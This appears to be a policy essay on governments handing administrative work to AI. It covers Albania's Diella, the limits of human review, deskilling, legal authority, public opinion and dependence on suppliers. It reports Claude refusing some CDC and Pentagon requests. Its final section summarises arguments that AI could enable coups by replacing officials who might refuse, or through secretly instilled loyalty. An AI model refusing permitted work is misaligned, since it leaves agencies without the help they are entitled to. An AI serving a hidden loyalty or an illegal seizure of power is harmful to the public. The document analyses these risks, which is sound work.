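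More than a year later, there is no public sign that Diella has decided any tenders. *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (Kalemi, 2026) reports that Diella presented a new model of centralised procurement on 17 November 2026. But in the government's own account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said that work on the new electronic procurement system was only about to start and that people would still make the decisions. Diella is eventually meant to compile a file on each business from more than 40 public registers, so that bidders no longer have to collect documents. It would also oversee the writing of technical specifications, the setting of price ceilings and the evaluation of bids.

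The start date is also uncertain. On 7 October, Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) reported that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, had said AI would start being used in procurement that autumn. An undated government notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives her target as the autumn of the following year.

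Diella can't take a bribe, but the people who choose its data or write its instructions can, so using it doesn't guarantee an honest tender. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the agency that developed Diella is under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. The allegation is against the agency, not the software. An AI system could score every bid correctly and still choose an official's favoured company if the official wrote a specification that only that company meets.

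Albania has figures to compare later results with. Rama said 2.4% of procurement procedures in the previous year involved direct negotiation without prior notice, down from 31% in 2012, and 23% of contracts in 2025 had a single bidder, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. The improvement since 2012 came before Diella had any role in awarding contracts, so an evaluation should use the recent figures as its baseline, not those from 2012. It should also look for collusion, because companies that rig a tender can submit several bids.

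AI tools that officials already use tend to have much less authority. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports a US State Department official's estimate that the department's chatbot, StateChat, saves people about two hours a week on average. That estimate doesn't cover whether their work got better or worse.

| Programme | What officials announced | Status in early December 2026 | Published results |
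|---|---|---|---|
| UAE federal agents | Half of sectors, services and operations within two years | Strategy approved, training and partnerships under way | Apparently none |
| Mira (UAE) | Exclusive platform for government services | Due in March 2027 | None yet |
| Dubai accelerator | Assessment of hundreds of uses in 33 entities | Launched in October | Apparently none |
| Diella (Albania) | Oversight of all public procurement | New procurement system not yet built | No known tender decisions |
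| StateChat (US) | Chatbot for State Department staff | In use | An official's estimate of time saved |

### A reviewer for every decision

Governments usually respond to worries about such systems by promising that a person will check the AI's work. At an event in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called this "untenable" because cuts had left the department without enough staff or contract support. Will reports that Rojas wants agents to do the work and then report back, which in practice means that people would review the work afterwards instead of approving it first. Rojas would allow this only for agents with minimal privileges, on networks that the agency has analysed and continuously monitors. At the same event, Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection argued for keeping people in the loop.

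Rojas was giving an opinion at a conference, not announcing department policy. The proposed safeguards are mainly about security. Network monitoring can catch an agent opening a file without permission, but not an agent that has all the right permissions and refuses a farmer's loan for a bad reason.

Still, Rojas has a point about staffing. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a day and a reviewer spends one minute on each. The reviews take about 167 hours a day, so the agency needs about 21 reviewers working eight hours each without a break. If reading a file properly takes ten minutes, the agency needs about 208. If 1% of the AI's decisions are wrong and the reviewers catch half of them, 50 errors get through every day.

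Reviewers also make mistakes of their own. Let $e$ be the share of decisions that the AI gets wrong, $d$ the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and $f$ the share of correct decisions that they wrongly overturn. Checking reduces the number of errors only if

$$ed > (1-e)f.$$

Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong, and reviewers correct half of those errors. Review then reduces the total number of errors only if reviewers wrongly overturn less than about 0.5% of the correct decisions. If they overturn 1%, they fix 50 errors a day and create 99 new ones. This is a real risk, since most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than it would have done. If the AI improves until only 0.1% of its decisions are wrong, and reviewers still correct half the errors, review helps only if they wrongly overturn fewer than about one in 2,000 correct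 decisions.

Counting errors can undervalue reviewers, because some errors do far more harm than others. Preventing one family from wrongly losing its home may outweigh making a dozen needless corrections to postal addresses. But a reviewer with one minute per file will usually find the obvious errors, which aren't necessarily the most harmful.

### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

The 21 reviewers may catch fewer than half of the errors. Each would see about 480 decisions a day, of which only about five would be wrong, and people are bad at finding rare things. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for a tool. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

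Automation bias adds to this problem. Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that flagged nearly every problem. When the aid missed one, those students often missed it too, although the instruments showed it clearly. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

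Experiments with LLMs have found similar effects. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors LLM advice on six medical cases, with deliberate errors in three of the cases for a randomly chosen half of the doctors.

| Experiment | Measure | Comparison | With faulty automation |
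|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues, students | Problems noticed | 97% (no aid) | 59% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, least experienced radiologists | Correct ratings | 80% (correct suggestions) | 20% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, most experienced radiologists | Correct ratings | 82% (correct suggestions) | 46% |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants | Correct answers | 84% (no AI) | 60% to 70% |
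| Qazi and colleagues, doctors | Diagnostic score | 85% (correct advice) | 73% |

Experience helped the radiologists a good deal, but even the most experienced were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Training in how to use AI seems to help less. The doctors had taken a 20-hour course on it before the experiment. Consultants who got a short introduction to using GPT-4 did worse (60%) than those who got GPT-4 alone (70%). The UAE therefore shouldn't assume that 80,000 employees who have learned to use agents will also be good at catching their errors.

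The LLMs in these experiments were much weaker than those of late 2026, which would make fewer mistakes, but people might not catch the mistakes that remain. In a separate experiment, Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged applications less accurately than those with the weaker one. This fits Niu's prediction that officials check less as a system improves.

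However, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and found that people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. Officials may defer to any adviser who seems competent. Automation bias would then be part of a more general tendency, but it would be no less dangerous, because one AI system can advise every official in a department at once.

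Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together improved on both when people outperformed the AI, but adding people made the results worse when the AI was better. A human check is therefore most valuable where officials know something the AI doesn't, such as what a caseworker saw on a home visit, and least valuable in routine work the AI already does better, which governments will probably automate first.

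Official policy has mostly ignored these findings. Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Green also argued that such policies can make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person who is supposed to catch its errors. Green would instead require the agency to show, before it deploys a system, that the system suits the task and that the planned supervision works, and then to submit that evidence for public review. This is a sensible test for any official plan, and meeting it would take evidence such as the measured share of errors that supervisors catch, rather than a slogan about humans leading.

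### Skills that fade

Supervisors also need to be able to do the work themselves, and AI may erode that ability. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four endoscopy centres in Poland that had started using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

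Those patients were not randomly assigned, so differences between the two groups, or a change in the doctors' workload, could explain part of the fall. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's prompts and paid less attention without them. The result for patients is the same either way, but attention may recover within days, while a lost skill needs retraining.

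Pilots are a useful comparison because they have flown with automation for decades. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with reduced automation. Even pilots who rarely practised could still control the aircraft well by hand. The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks that the computer normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Most government casework resembles these mental tasks.

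New staff may never acquire the skill. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with ordinary access to GPT-4 did 48% better in practice than those without it, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Similarly, an agency could have trainees decide a case before they see the AI's answer.

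### Using reviewers better

The agency with 21 reviewers could focus them on the riskiest decisions. Suppose its software can pick out the 1,000 riskiest each day, and these contain 70 of the 100 errors. Reviewers who spend nine minutes on each and catch 80% of those 70 errors would stop 56, slightly more than the 50 they caught by glancing at every decision. They would also have 1,000 minutes left, enough to examine 100 of the other 9,000 decisions for ten minutes each.

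These 100 should be a random sample, because the software may be wrong about which decisions are risky. With 30 errors a day among the 9,000, the sample would turn up about seven a month. If it turned up 20, the agency would know the ranking had stopped working. But sampling is a poor defence against rare disasters. An error that occurs once a day would appear in the sample only about once every 90 working days, so the agency would still need hard limits on what the AI can do.

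A Swedish breast-screening trial shows that directing human attention in this way can work. Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) reported on about 80,000 women, half of whom had their mammograms read by two radiologists, as is normal. For the other half, AI scored the scans first, then one radiologist read the lower-risk scans and two read the highest-risk ones. Radiologists detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.1 in the standard group, with 44% fewer readings and no increase in false alarms. A radiologist still looked at every scan, so the trial is better evidence for focusing human attention on the riskiest cases than for removing people from the process.

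Managers can also measure how well reviewers do. Airport security software projects images of fictional weapons onto X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert and record how many they miss. An agency could mix 50 invented errors into each day's review queue and remove them before they took effect. After a month, it would know what share of these errors its reviewers catch, to within about three percentage points. Albania could test its officials and Diella this way on old tenders, including some that investigators have shown to be rigged.

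The design of the screen also affects how much people rely on wrong AI advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people relied on it less when they had to think first, for instance by making their own decision before seeing the advice, than when the advice just came with an explanation. Designs that make people think first take longer, and participants liked them less, so they suit the 1,000 risky cases better than all 10,000.

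Appeals bring in information that reviewers lack, because the person affected often knows what is wrong. But hardly anyone appeals a payment they shouldn't have received, so the agency still needs its random sample. An independent check also has to start from different evidence. If a second AI system reads the same incorrect employment record, it will probably approve the same wrong decision, whereas a phone call to the employer might expose the error.

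Checking a random sample of an AI system's decisions helps only if someone acts on the results. An agency could decide beforehand that, if the error rate in the sample exceeds 2%, staff will go back to approving decisions before they take effect, rather than reviewing them afterwards, until someone has found the cause. Setting this threshold in advance matters most where ministers are assessed on how fast they adopt AI, because they would otherwise have a reason to wait for more data.

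The agency also needs a way to keep working when the AI has to stop. If an official takes 15 minutes to decide a case by hand, the 21 reviewers can handle about 670 of the usual 10,000 cases a day, or 7%. Handling all of them would take about 313 people. A fallback plan therefore has to specify which cases come first, which decisions can wait, and which other staff can help. Officials should rehearse it on real cases several times a year, with the AI switched off. For the UAE, this means keeping another way to apply for urgent services when Mira is down, even if Mira is officially the only channel.

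## Legal authority and public consent

A public body needs legal authority for whatever it does, and making better decisions doesn't give it that authority. A court could therefore overturn an agency's decisions even if the agency supervised its AI well.

### Why a better decision can be invalid

Suppose a statute lets the health minister, or an official the minister appoints, order hospitals to hand over medicine in a declared emergency, after considering the needs of remote areas. An AI agent finds a division of the 6,000 antibiotic doses that would save more lives than the ministry's plan, and sends hospitals the orders itself. A hospital that wants to keep its stock could challenge the order on several grounds. If nobody declared an emergency, the power didn't exist. If no appointed official made the order, the wrong party used the power. If the ministry can't explain how the agent treated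 remote areas, a judge can't tell whether the agent considered their needs. If the hospital had no chance to object, the procedure may have been unfair. Judges usually ask whether an order was lawful, not whether it was the best one, so evidence that the agent's plan would save more lives wouldn't overcome these objections.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) recounts an example from American railways. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to deal with discriminatory freight rates, and the commission began setting rates itself. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that it couldn't, because Congress hadn't explicitly given it that power. The ruling turned on the commission's authority, not the quality of its rates, so better economics wouldn't have helped. Congress granted the power by statute in 1906.

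### When may a computer decide?

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Governments mostly need the last exception, so a parliament that wants to allow automated benefit decisions has to do so by law and protect the people affected.

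An official's sign-off doesn't necessarily take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. In a 2023 case about a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. In 2025 the court added that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

The EU is revising the GDPR. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that member states had agreed on a negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. Its political groups were far apart earlier that month, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). For now, the existing Article 22 applies.

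The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including many that decide on benefits, assess asylum claims, prioritise emergency calls or help judges apply the law. Agencies must have competent people oversee these systems and, in most cases, must assess the effects on people's rights before using them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July, described in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, delayed them. For suppliers and users of stand-alone systems, they now start on 2 December 2027, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). An agency that automates welfare claims today must comply with the GDPR, but not yet with most of the AI Act's high-risk rules.

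Australian courts have considered whether a computer can make a "decision". A taxpayer named Pintarich received a computer-generated letter that seemed to accept about A\$839,000 as full payment of his tax debt, including interest. He paid, and the tax office later demanded more interest. In 2018 a majority of the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the majority reasoned that a decision requires an authorised officer to reach a conclusion through a mental process, and no officer had done so. The dissenting judge thought the law should adapt to automation. The ruling shows that requiring a human decision doesn't always protect citizens, since here it meant the tax office wasn't bound by its own letter.

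Parliament can change this result. Australia's social security and migration laws already let officials arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions, which then count as the officials' own. These provisions establish who made a decision, but the decision must still follow the rest of the law, so they couldn't have made Robodebt's income averaging lawful. From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will require organisations to disclose certain automated decisions that use personal information.

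Australians can challenge government decisions through tribunals, courts and the Ombudsman. But *Designing for Contestation* (2021) warns that reviewing individual decisions may not reveal a flaw built into an algorithm. Even when an appeal exposes one, the agency may keep using the algorithm, as happened with Robodebt. A right of appeal therefore works better if someone also looks for patterns across cases and can suspend the system.

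*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) points out that US law generally requires officials to explain why they deny someone a benefit. They must give their true reasons, not a plausible justification they thought of later. It is hard to guarantee that the reasons an LLM gives for a decision are the ones that led to it.

In US law, accuracy matters when courts decide what kind of hearing a person should get. They weigh what the person could lose, the risk of a mistake, how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the burden on the government. A very accurate AI system could therefore weaken the case for a full hearing before an agency stops a payment. The agency would need good evidence that the system is accurate for people in that situation, because an average over all claims might hide poor accuracy for a particular group.

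### How much should the law allow?

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues for limited delegation to AI, subject to review. Congress already faces a principal-agent problem when it delegates to agencies, which know more than it does and may drift from their purpose. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and be explicit when it delegates questions of major importance. Courts then check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave reasons, even when they can't judge the science. The public can often also comment before a rule takes effect, which brings in local knowledge.

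Caputo's paper is about using AI to govern AI, not about public administration. In one example, an AI system proposes how dangerous a model must seem before its developer runs a full safety evaluation, and an accountable person accepts or rejects the proposal. The same arrangement could work for dividing the antibiotics. Parliament would set the aim, the AI system would propose who gets how much, and an official would have to approve any large change from the usual pattern.

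Two of these controls may be weaker for AI than they look. The Supreme Court hasn't struck down a law for lacking an intelligible principle since 1935, so Congress can satisfy the test with vague instructions. An AI system told to allocate medicine "in the public interest" would have to choose the weights for different hospitals itself. Written reasons are also less useful when an LLM drafts them, because a human official may notice a mistake in an order while writing its justification. Caputo suggests monitoring a model's reasoning or examining its internal workings to find its real reasons, but these methods are still imperfect.

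In the 2026 article, Caputo argues that AI could make government easier to scrutinise. Human administration is already hard to follow. A recent revision of the US limit on fine-particle pollution took three years to change one number, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page preamble. AI could help courts, legislators and citizens to search such a record and find the assumptions behind the decision. Caputo proposes three legal changes to go with it:

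- Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions.
- An update that in effect changed a rule would require the same kind of process as changing the rule openly.
- Courts would defer to an agency for having audited its AI properly, instead of deferring to its expertise.

The second change would close a gap. An updated model might approve the same share of benefit claims as before but refuse twice as many from seasonal workers. Those workers would then face a stricter rule even though nobody had amended the regulation. The third change depends on how good the audits are, and an audit that measured only average accuracy could miss these refusals. Better scrutiny also doesn't give anyone the power to stop a bad decision, and Caputo describes it as only a precondition for accountability. The proposal is plausible but untested. Researchers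 could test it by planting errors in old agency records and measuring how many more of them judges' clerks find with AI than without it.

More fundamentally, Blycha and colleagues question whether a constitution that assumes human office-holders allows governments to delegate core functions to autonomous systems that nobody can meaningfully oversee at scale. They make the point briefly, in a paper that mainly promotes their own design for registering AI agents. The registry would record which official holds a power and what the agent may do, and software would refer anything outside those limits to that official.

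The doubt is strongest for courts. Australia's constitution requires federal judges to retire at 70, a rule that makes little sense when applied to software. The doubt is weaker for routine administration, where Parliament has for years allowed computers to make decisions. The hardest cases are between these two, where an official legally holds the power but never sees most of the ten thousand decisions made in their name each day. A registry could prove who was responsible for a decision, but not that this person understood it. Canada avoids part of the problem by sorting federal automated decision systems into four impact levels and requiring a human to make the final decision at the top two.

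Limited delegation is the easiest of these positions to put into practice, because legislatures and courts already have the tools. It will work best when the statute is specific enough that a court could tell whether the AI had followed it.

### What people say they would accept

People may oppose delegating decisions to AI even when the law allows it. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024) gives the best detail on which uses people accept. It surveyed more than 3,000 people in ten European countries, according to Davies (2024). Respondents answered the question "Are you comfortable with the following decisions being made by AI?" by accepting full automation, accepting AI with some human supervision, or opposing it.

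| Decision | Fully automatic | With some supervision | Against | Against in UK | Against in Romania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching job seekers with jobs | 24.5% | 54.4% | 21.1% | 31.4% | 12.4% |
| Managing city traffic | 22.8% | 54.6% | 22.6% | 35.7% | 16.0% |
| Processing tax returns | 16.2% | 48.7% | 35.1% | 51.4% | 24.5% |
| Deciding welfare eligibility and amounts | 12.4% | 46.2% | 41.4% | 61.0% | 21.3% |
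| Assessing visa eligibility | 9.8% | 39.6% | 50.6% | 65.8% | 29.1% |
| Deciding parole eligibility | 7.9% | 28.1% | 64.0% | 79.5% | 44.2% |

Opposition was about three times as high for parole as for job matching, and no more than a quarter of people accepted full automation for any decision. The country mattered almost as much as the task, since Britons objected to automated tax returns more than Romanians did to automated parole decisions. The question did not define "supervision", so people who accepted AI with supervision may have assumed that the supervisor would catch its mistakes. The experiments on automation bias give little reason to expect this.

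The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports how confident people were that government agencies would achieve six good outcomes with AI. On average across member countries, 43% were confident of better-tailored services, but only 35% were confident of fair treatment, and 35% weren't confident of any of the six outcomes. Confidence was low in some countries with high trust in government and fairly high in Korea and Switzerland. Within countries, however, people who trusted their government tended to be more optimistic about its use of AI.

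In a conjoint study, people compare hypothetical systems whose features vary at random, which lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters. Laszlo Horvath and colleagues (2023) ran one in Britain on systems that process permit applications, and found that more human involvement made people more willing to accept them. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) asked 572 people in Germany to judge different ways of setting the EU budget. Participants rated politicians working with an algorithm about as highly as politicians alone on the process and the results, but considered this arrangement less democratic. They tended to see an algorithm deciding alone as illegitimate.

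### Distrust of politicians isn't consent

Some polls seem to show much more enthusiasm. In 2019, IE University's *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* reported results from eight countries. Two years later, its *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots* put support at 51% overall and 31% in Britain. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) explains that the survey asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of parliamentarians and giving the freed seats to an AI. That question was milder than the headline, since human members could have kept the remaining seats.

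The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked people more directly what they want in the ninth round of its international surveys, called Global Dialogues. Of 1,103 people in 69 countries, 36.6% thought AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives, but only 3.7% said they most wanted an AI to make community decisions on their behalf. So at most about one in ten of those who thought AI could make better decisions gave that answer.

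Of the respondents, 49.7% wanted to decide for themselves with an AI helping them understand the issues, and only 8.4% wanted another person to decide for them, so their objection isn't simply hostility to AI. Even when asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than people, 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence.

The participants were online volunteers, and 67% were under 35, so the results don't represent the world's population. The bias probably makes AI look more popular than it is. In IE University's 2024 survey, 34.8% of people aged 18 to 24 said they would trust an app to vote for them, compared with 8.8% of those aged 65 and over.

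The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. The project's *Democracy and AI* gives the same figure for people who think AI could make better decisions than local representatives, but Agnew, the project's research director, puts a very similar belief about government representatives at 37%. The 58% figure is therefore weak evidence that most people think AI would govern better.

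Even a reliable majority wouldn't amount to consent, because people can think someone would govern better than the current officeholder without authorising that person to govern. The polls also don't specify who would control the AI, and in the 2025 index 55% of people trusted chatbots but only about 34% trusted the companies that make them. People who distrust politicians may have even less reason to accept an AI system that those politicians buy and instruct. In the ninth round, 48.7% said that a main obstacle to having a say in community decisions was that their view wouldn't change anything, and handing those decisions to AI could make that problem worse.

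Consent also requires that people know what they are agreeing to and can withdraw their agreement. In the 2024 European survey, 60.9% of respondents didn't know that their government used AI to deliver services, and 86.5% wanted governments to get citizens' approval before using it for the six decisions in the table. A parliament could come closer to real consent by holding a public debate and then passing a law that authorises AI for one kind of decision and expires after three years unless members vote to renew it.

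## Supplier dependence, concentrated power and loss of control

Even if an AI system coordinated a public function well, with parliament's authorisation and most people's approval, some risks would remain because they depend on who supplies the system, who commands it and what goals it learned in training. Good performance can increase these risks by giving an agency a reason to let its own experts go.

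### When an agency can't take the work back

The agency with 21 reviewers would need about 313 people to decide its 10,000 daily cases by hand. If training an official takes a year and an experienced official can train three at a time, the 21 reviewers could train 63 people in the first year, and the combined 84 could train another 252 in the second. The agency would need two years to recover, even if nobody left and the trainers did little else. If the reviewers had also left or lost the skill, the agency would have nobody to do the training.

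To test a replacement for a supplier's AI system, an agency needs past cases with all their documents and decisions made by competent people. After five years of automation, the recent cases contain only the AI's decisions, so a new system that matches them will copy the old one's mistakes. The supplier's software may also hold the only record of which exceptions officials allowed and why.

A supplier can charge an agency more when the agency depends on it. If switching would cost \$40 million and the contract lasts four years, the supplier can charge up to \$10 million a year more than an equally good rival before switching saves money. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, expects the US government's bargaining power to shrink as fewer companies develop the most advanced AI. An agency without its own experts will also struggle to tell whether a rival's product is better.

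The best reply is that governments have always depended on suppliers, and an LLM may be easier to replace than most software because its instructions are in ordinary language. Open-weight models, which a government can download and run on its own computers, are only months behind the best commercial ones, according to Danielsson (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*. This is a good answer for the software, but replacing the model wouldn't bring back the staff. A new model would also need testing, since the same wording helped some supply-chain agents and hurt others.

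Xavier proposes reviewing dependence on suppliers every three or six months and deciding in advance what would trigger a suspension. An agency could also give a second supplier a tenth of its cases and have people decide a random sample without seeing the AI's answer. The sample would keep some officials in practice and provide fresh cases for testing a replacement.

Most agencies cannot build a top system alone. In a paper for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), Danielsson and Uthemann put the cost of a high-performing private system at hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions. They suggest that financial authorities work with domestic suppliers, over which the authorities can have more control. The Bank of Korea already runs its own platform on a domestic model.

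### The Pentagon and Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

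On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld one designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the Pentagon couldn't be sure Claude would perform as needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

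A month earlier, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had struck down the other designation. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for the company's public criticism. According to the evidence in that case, Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and can't see what users ask. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so their main remaining argument was that the government couldn't trust the company.

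The rulings partly reflect different laws, one covering manipulation by "any person" and the other sabotage by "an adversary". But the facts behind them are consistent. Anthropic could not switch Claude off during an operation, yet its training had already shaped what Claude would refuse to do. Every company that trains an LLM has this kind of influence. At the hearing in May, one of the judges said that, apart from the question of a kill switch, the concern remained because "The model is unpredictable", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

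The appeals ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court probably will. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Courts are now deciding how much influence a supplier may have over a model that the state uses.

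The dispute also tested how quickly a government can drop a supplier. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once. Three days after the president's order, the health department was telling employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", work it would ideally have done before it had to stop using Claude. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes Anthropic's complaint that the Pentagon required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using it.

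Civilian agencies face a milder version of the same problem. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to fix this. Even a short delay could matter in an outbreak, so an agency should test a model in advance on its real tasks, including unusual ones.

A government that uses a foreign supplier's AI also depends on that supplier's home government. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* reports that in June 2026 the US government used export-control powers to make Anthropic block access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A ministry abroad that had built its drug distribution around either model would have had no say in that decision and probably no way to appeal it.

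### Ten agencies, one model

Suppose a bank is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and ten agencies each assess it with 90% accuracy in either case. If the agencies make their mistakes independently, ten matching answers are overwhelming evidence. But if all ten get their answer from the same model, their agreement is no stronger evidence than a single assessment, and there is still a 10% chance that they are all wrong.

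| | Ten independent agencies | Ten agencies using one model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong answers | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that most agencies are wrong | About 1 in 6,800 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance that all ten are wrong | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 |
| Chance that the bank is sound if all ten approve it | Almost certain | 90% |

An auditor who checked only average accuracy would see no difference between the two columns. Real agencies would fall somewhere between them, because they would give the model different documents and instructions, and human agencies already share some blind spots.

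Danielsson expects financial firms and their supervisors to use the same few models, because only a handful of companies can afford to build the best ones. Supervisors are supposed to combine information from many firms to find dangers that no single firm can see. If they use the same model as the firms, they may miss the same danger and mistake the agreement for evidence that the danger doesn't exist. The argument is plausible, but Danielsson doesn't measure how often different institutions' AI systems make the same mistake.

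There is still a good case for sharing a model that is much more accurate. A shared model that was wrong only 1% of the time would cut the average number of wrong answers from 1 to 0.1. But most agencies would be wrong together 1% of the time, about 68 times as often as with ten independent agencies. Sharing makes sense when ten simultaneous mistakes do about ten times the harm of one, as with misrouted letters, but less so when they do far more, as when ten hospital regions run out of the same drug at once. A shared flaw is at least easier to fix everywhere once someone finds it.

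Buying from several suppliers offers less protection than it seems to. Danielsson notes that open-weight models are trained on much the same data as commercial ones, and the Systemic Risk Centre paper adds that systems from different suppliers may still react alike if they are retrained at similar times. The paper recommends that supervisors record which firms use which systems, so that they can at least see how concentrated their use is. As with checks on individual decisions, separate evidence, such as an inspector's count of the boxes in a warehouse, is probably a better safeguard than another supplier's system.

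### An attack on the worst day

A system that coordinates a whole government function is also an attractive target for cyberattacks. Danielsson argues that the harm from a cyberattack depends more on when it happens than on its size. A payment that fails to arrive on a calm day looks like a technical fault, but during a financial crisis it looks like a sign that the bank has run out of money, and the officials who would normally respond are already busy.

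If a system is under severe strain on 10 days in every 1,000, an attack on a random day has a 1% chance of falling on one of them. An attacker can wait for such a day, since strain in financial markets is easy to observe. In the port example, anyone could read about the closure in the news. An attacker can also cause the strain, perhaps with a convincing fake report that a bank is failing, or false messages from hospitals about their supplies. An agency that has survived many attacks on ordinary days may therefore be too confident.

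AI also helps defenders, and one central system may get better protection than ten small agencies could each afford. Danielsson thinks attackers still have the advantage, because they need to find only one weakness while defenders have to cover everything. That could change as AI gets better at finding and repairing flaws, but a central system's failure would still affect every agency that relies on it. A ministry should therefore practise responding to an attack during a simulated emergency, and keep its contact lists, stock records and manual ordering forms on a separate network.

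### Orders that nobody refuses

Suppose a minister wants to withhold antibiotics from districts that voted for the opposition. Today, planners, dispatchers and drivers would all have to cooperate, and any of them could refuse or tell a journalist. If an AI agent ran the whole operation, the minister might only need to change its instructions.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) make a larger version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Leaders have always needed other people to carry out their orders, which gives soldiers and officials some ability to stop an illegal seizure of power. In August 1991, for example, a KGB special unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. AI systems that could replace these people would remove that restraint. Davidson and colleagues also worry that someone could secretly train AI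 systems to be loyal to them, and that a small group could have sole access to the most powerful models.

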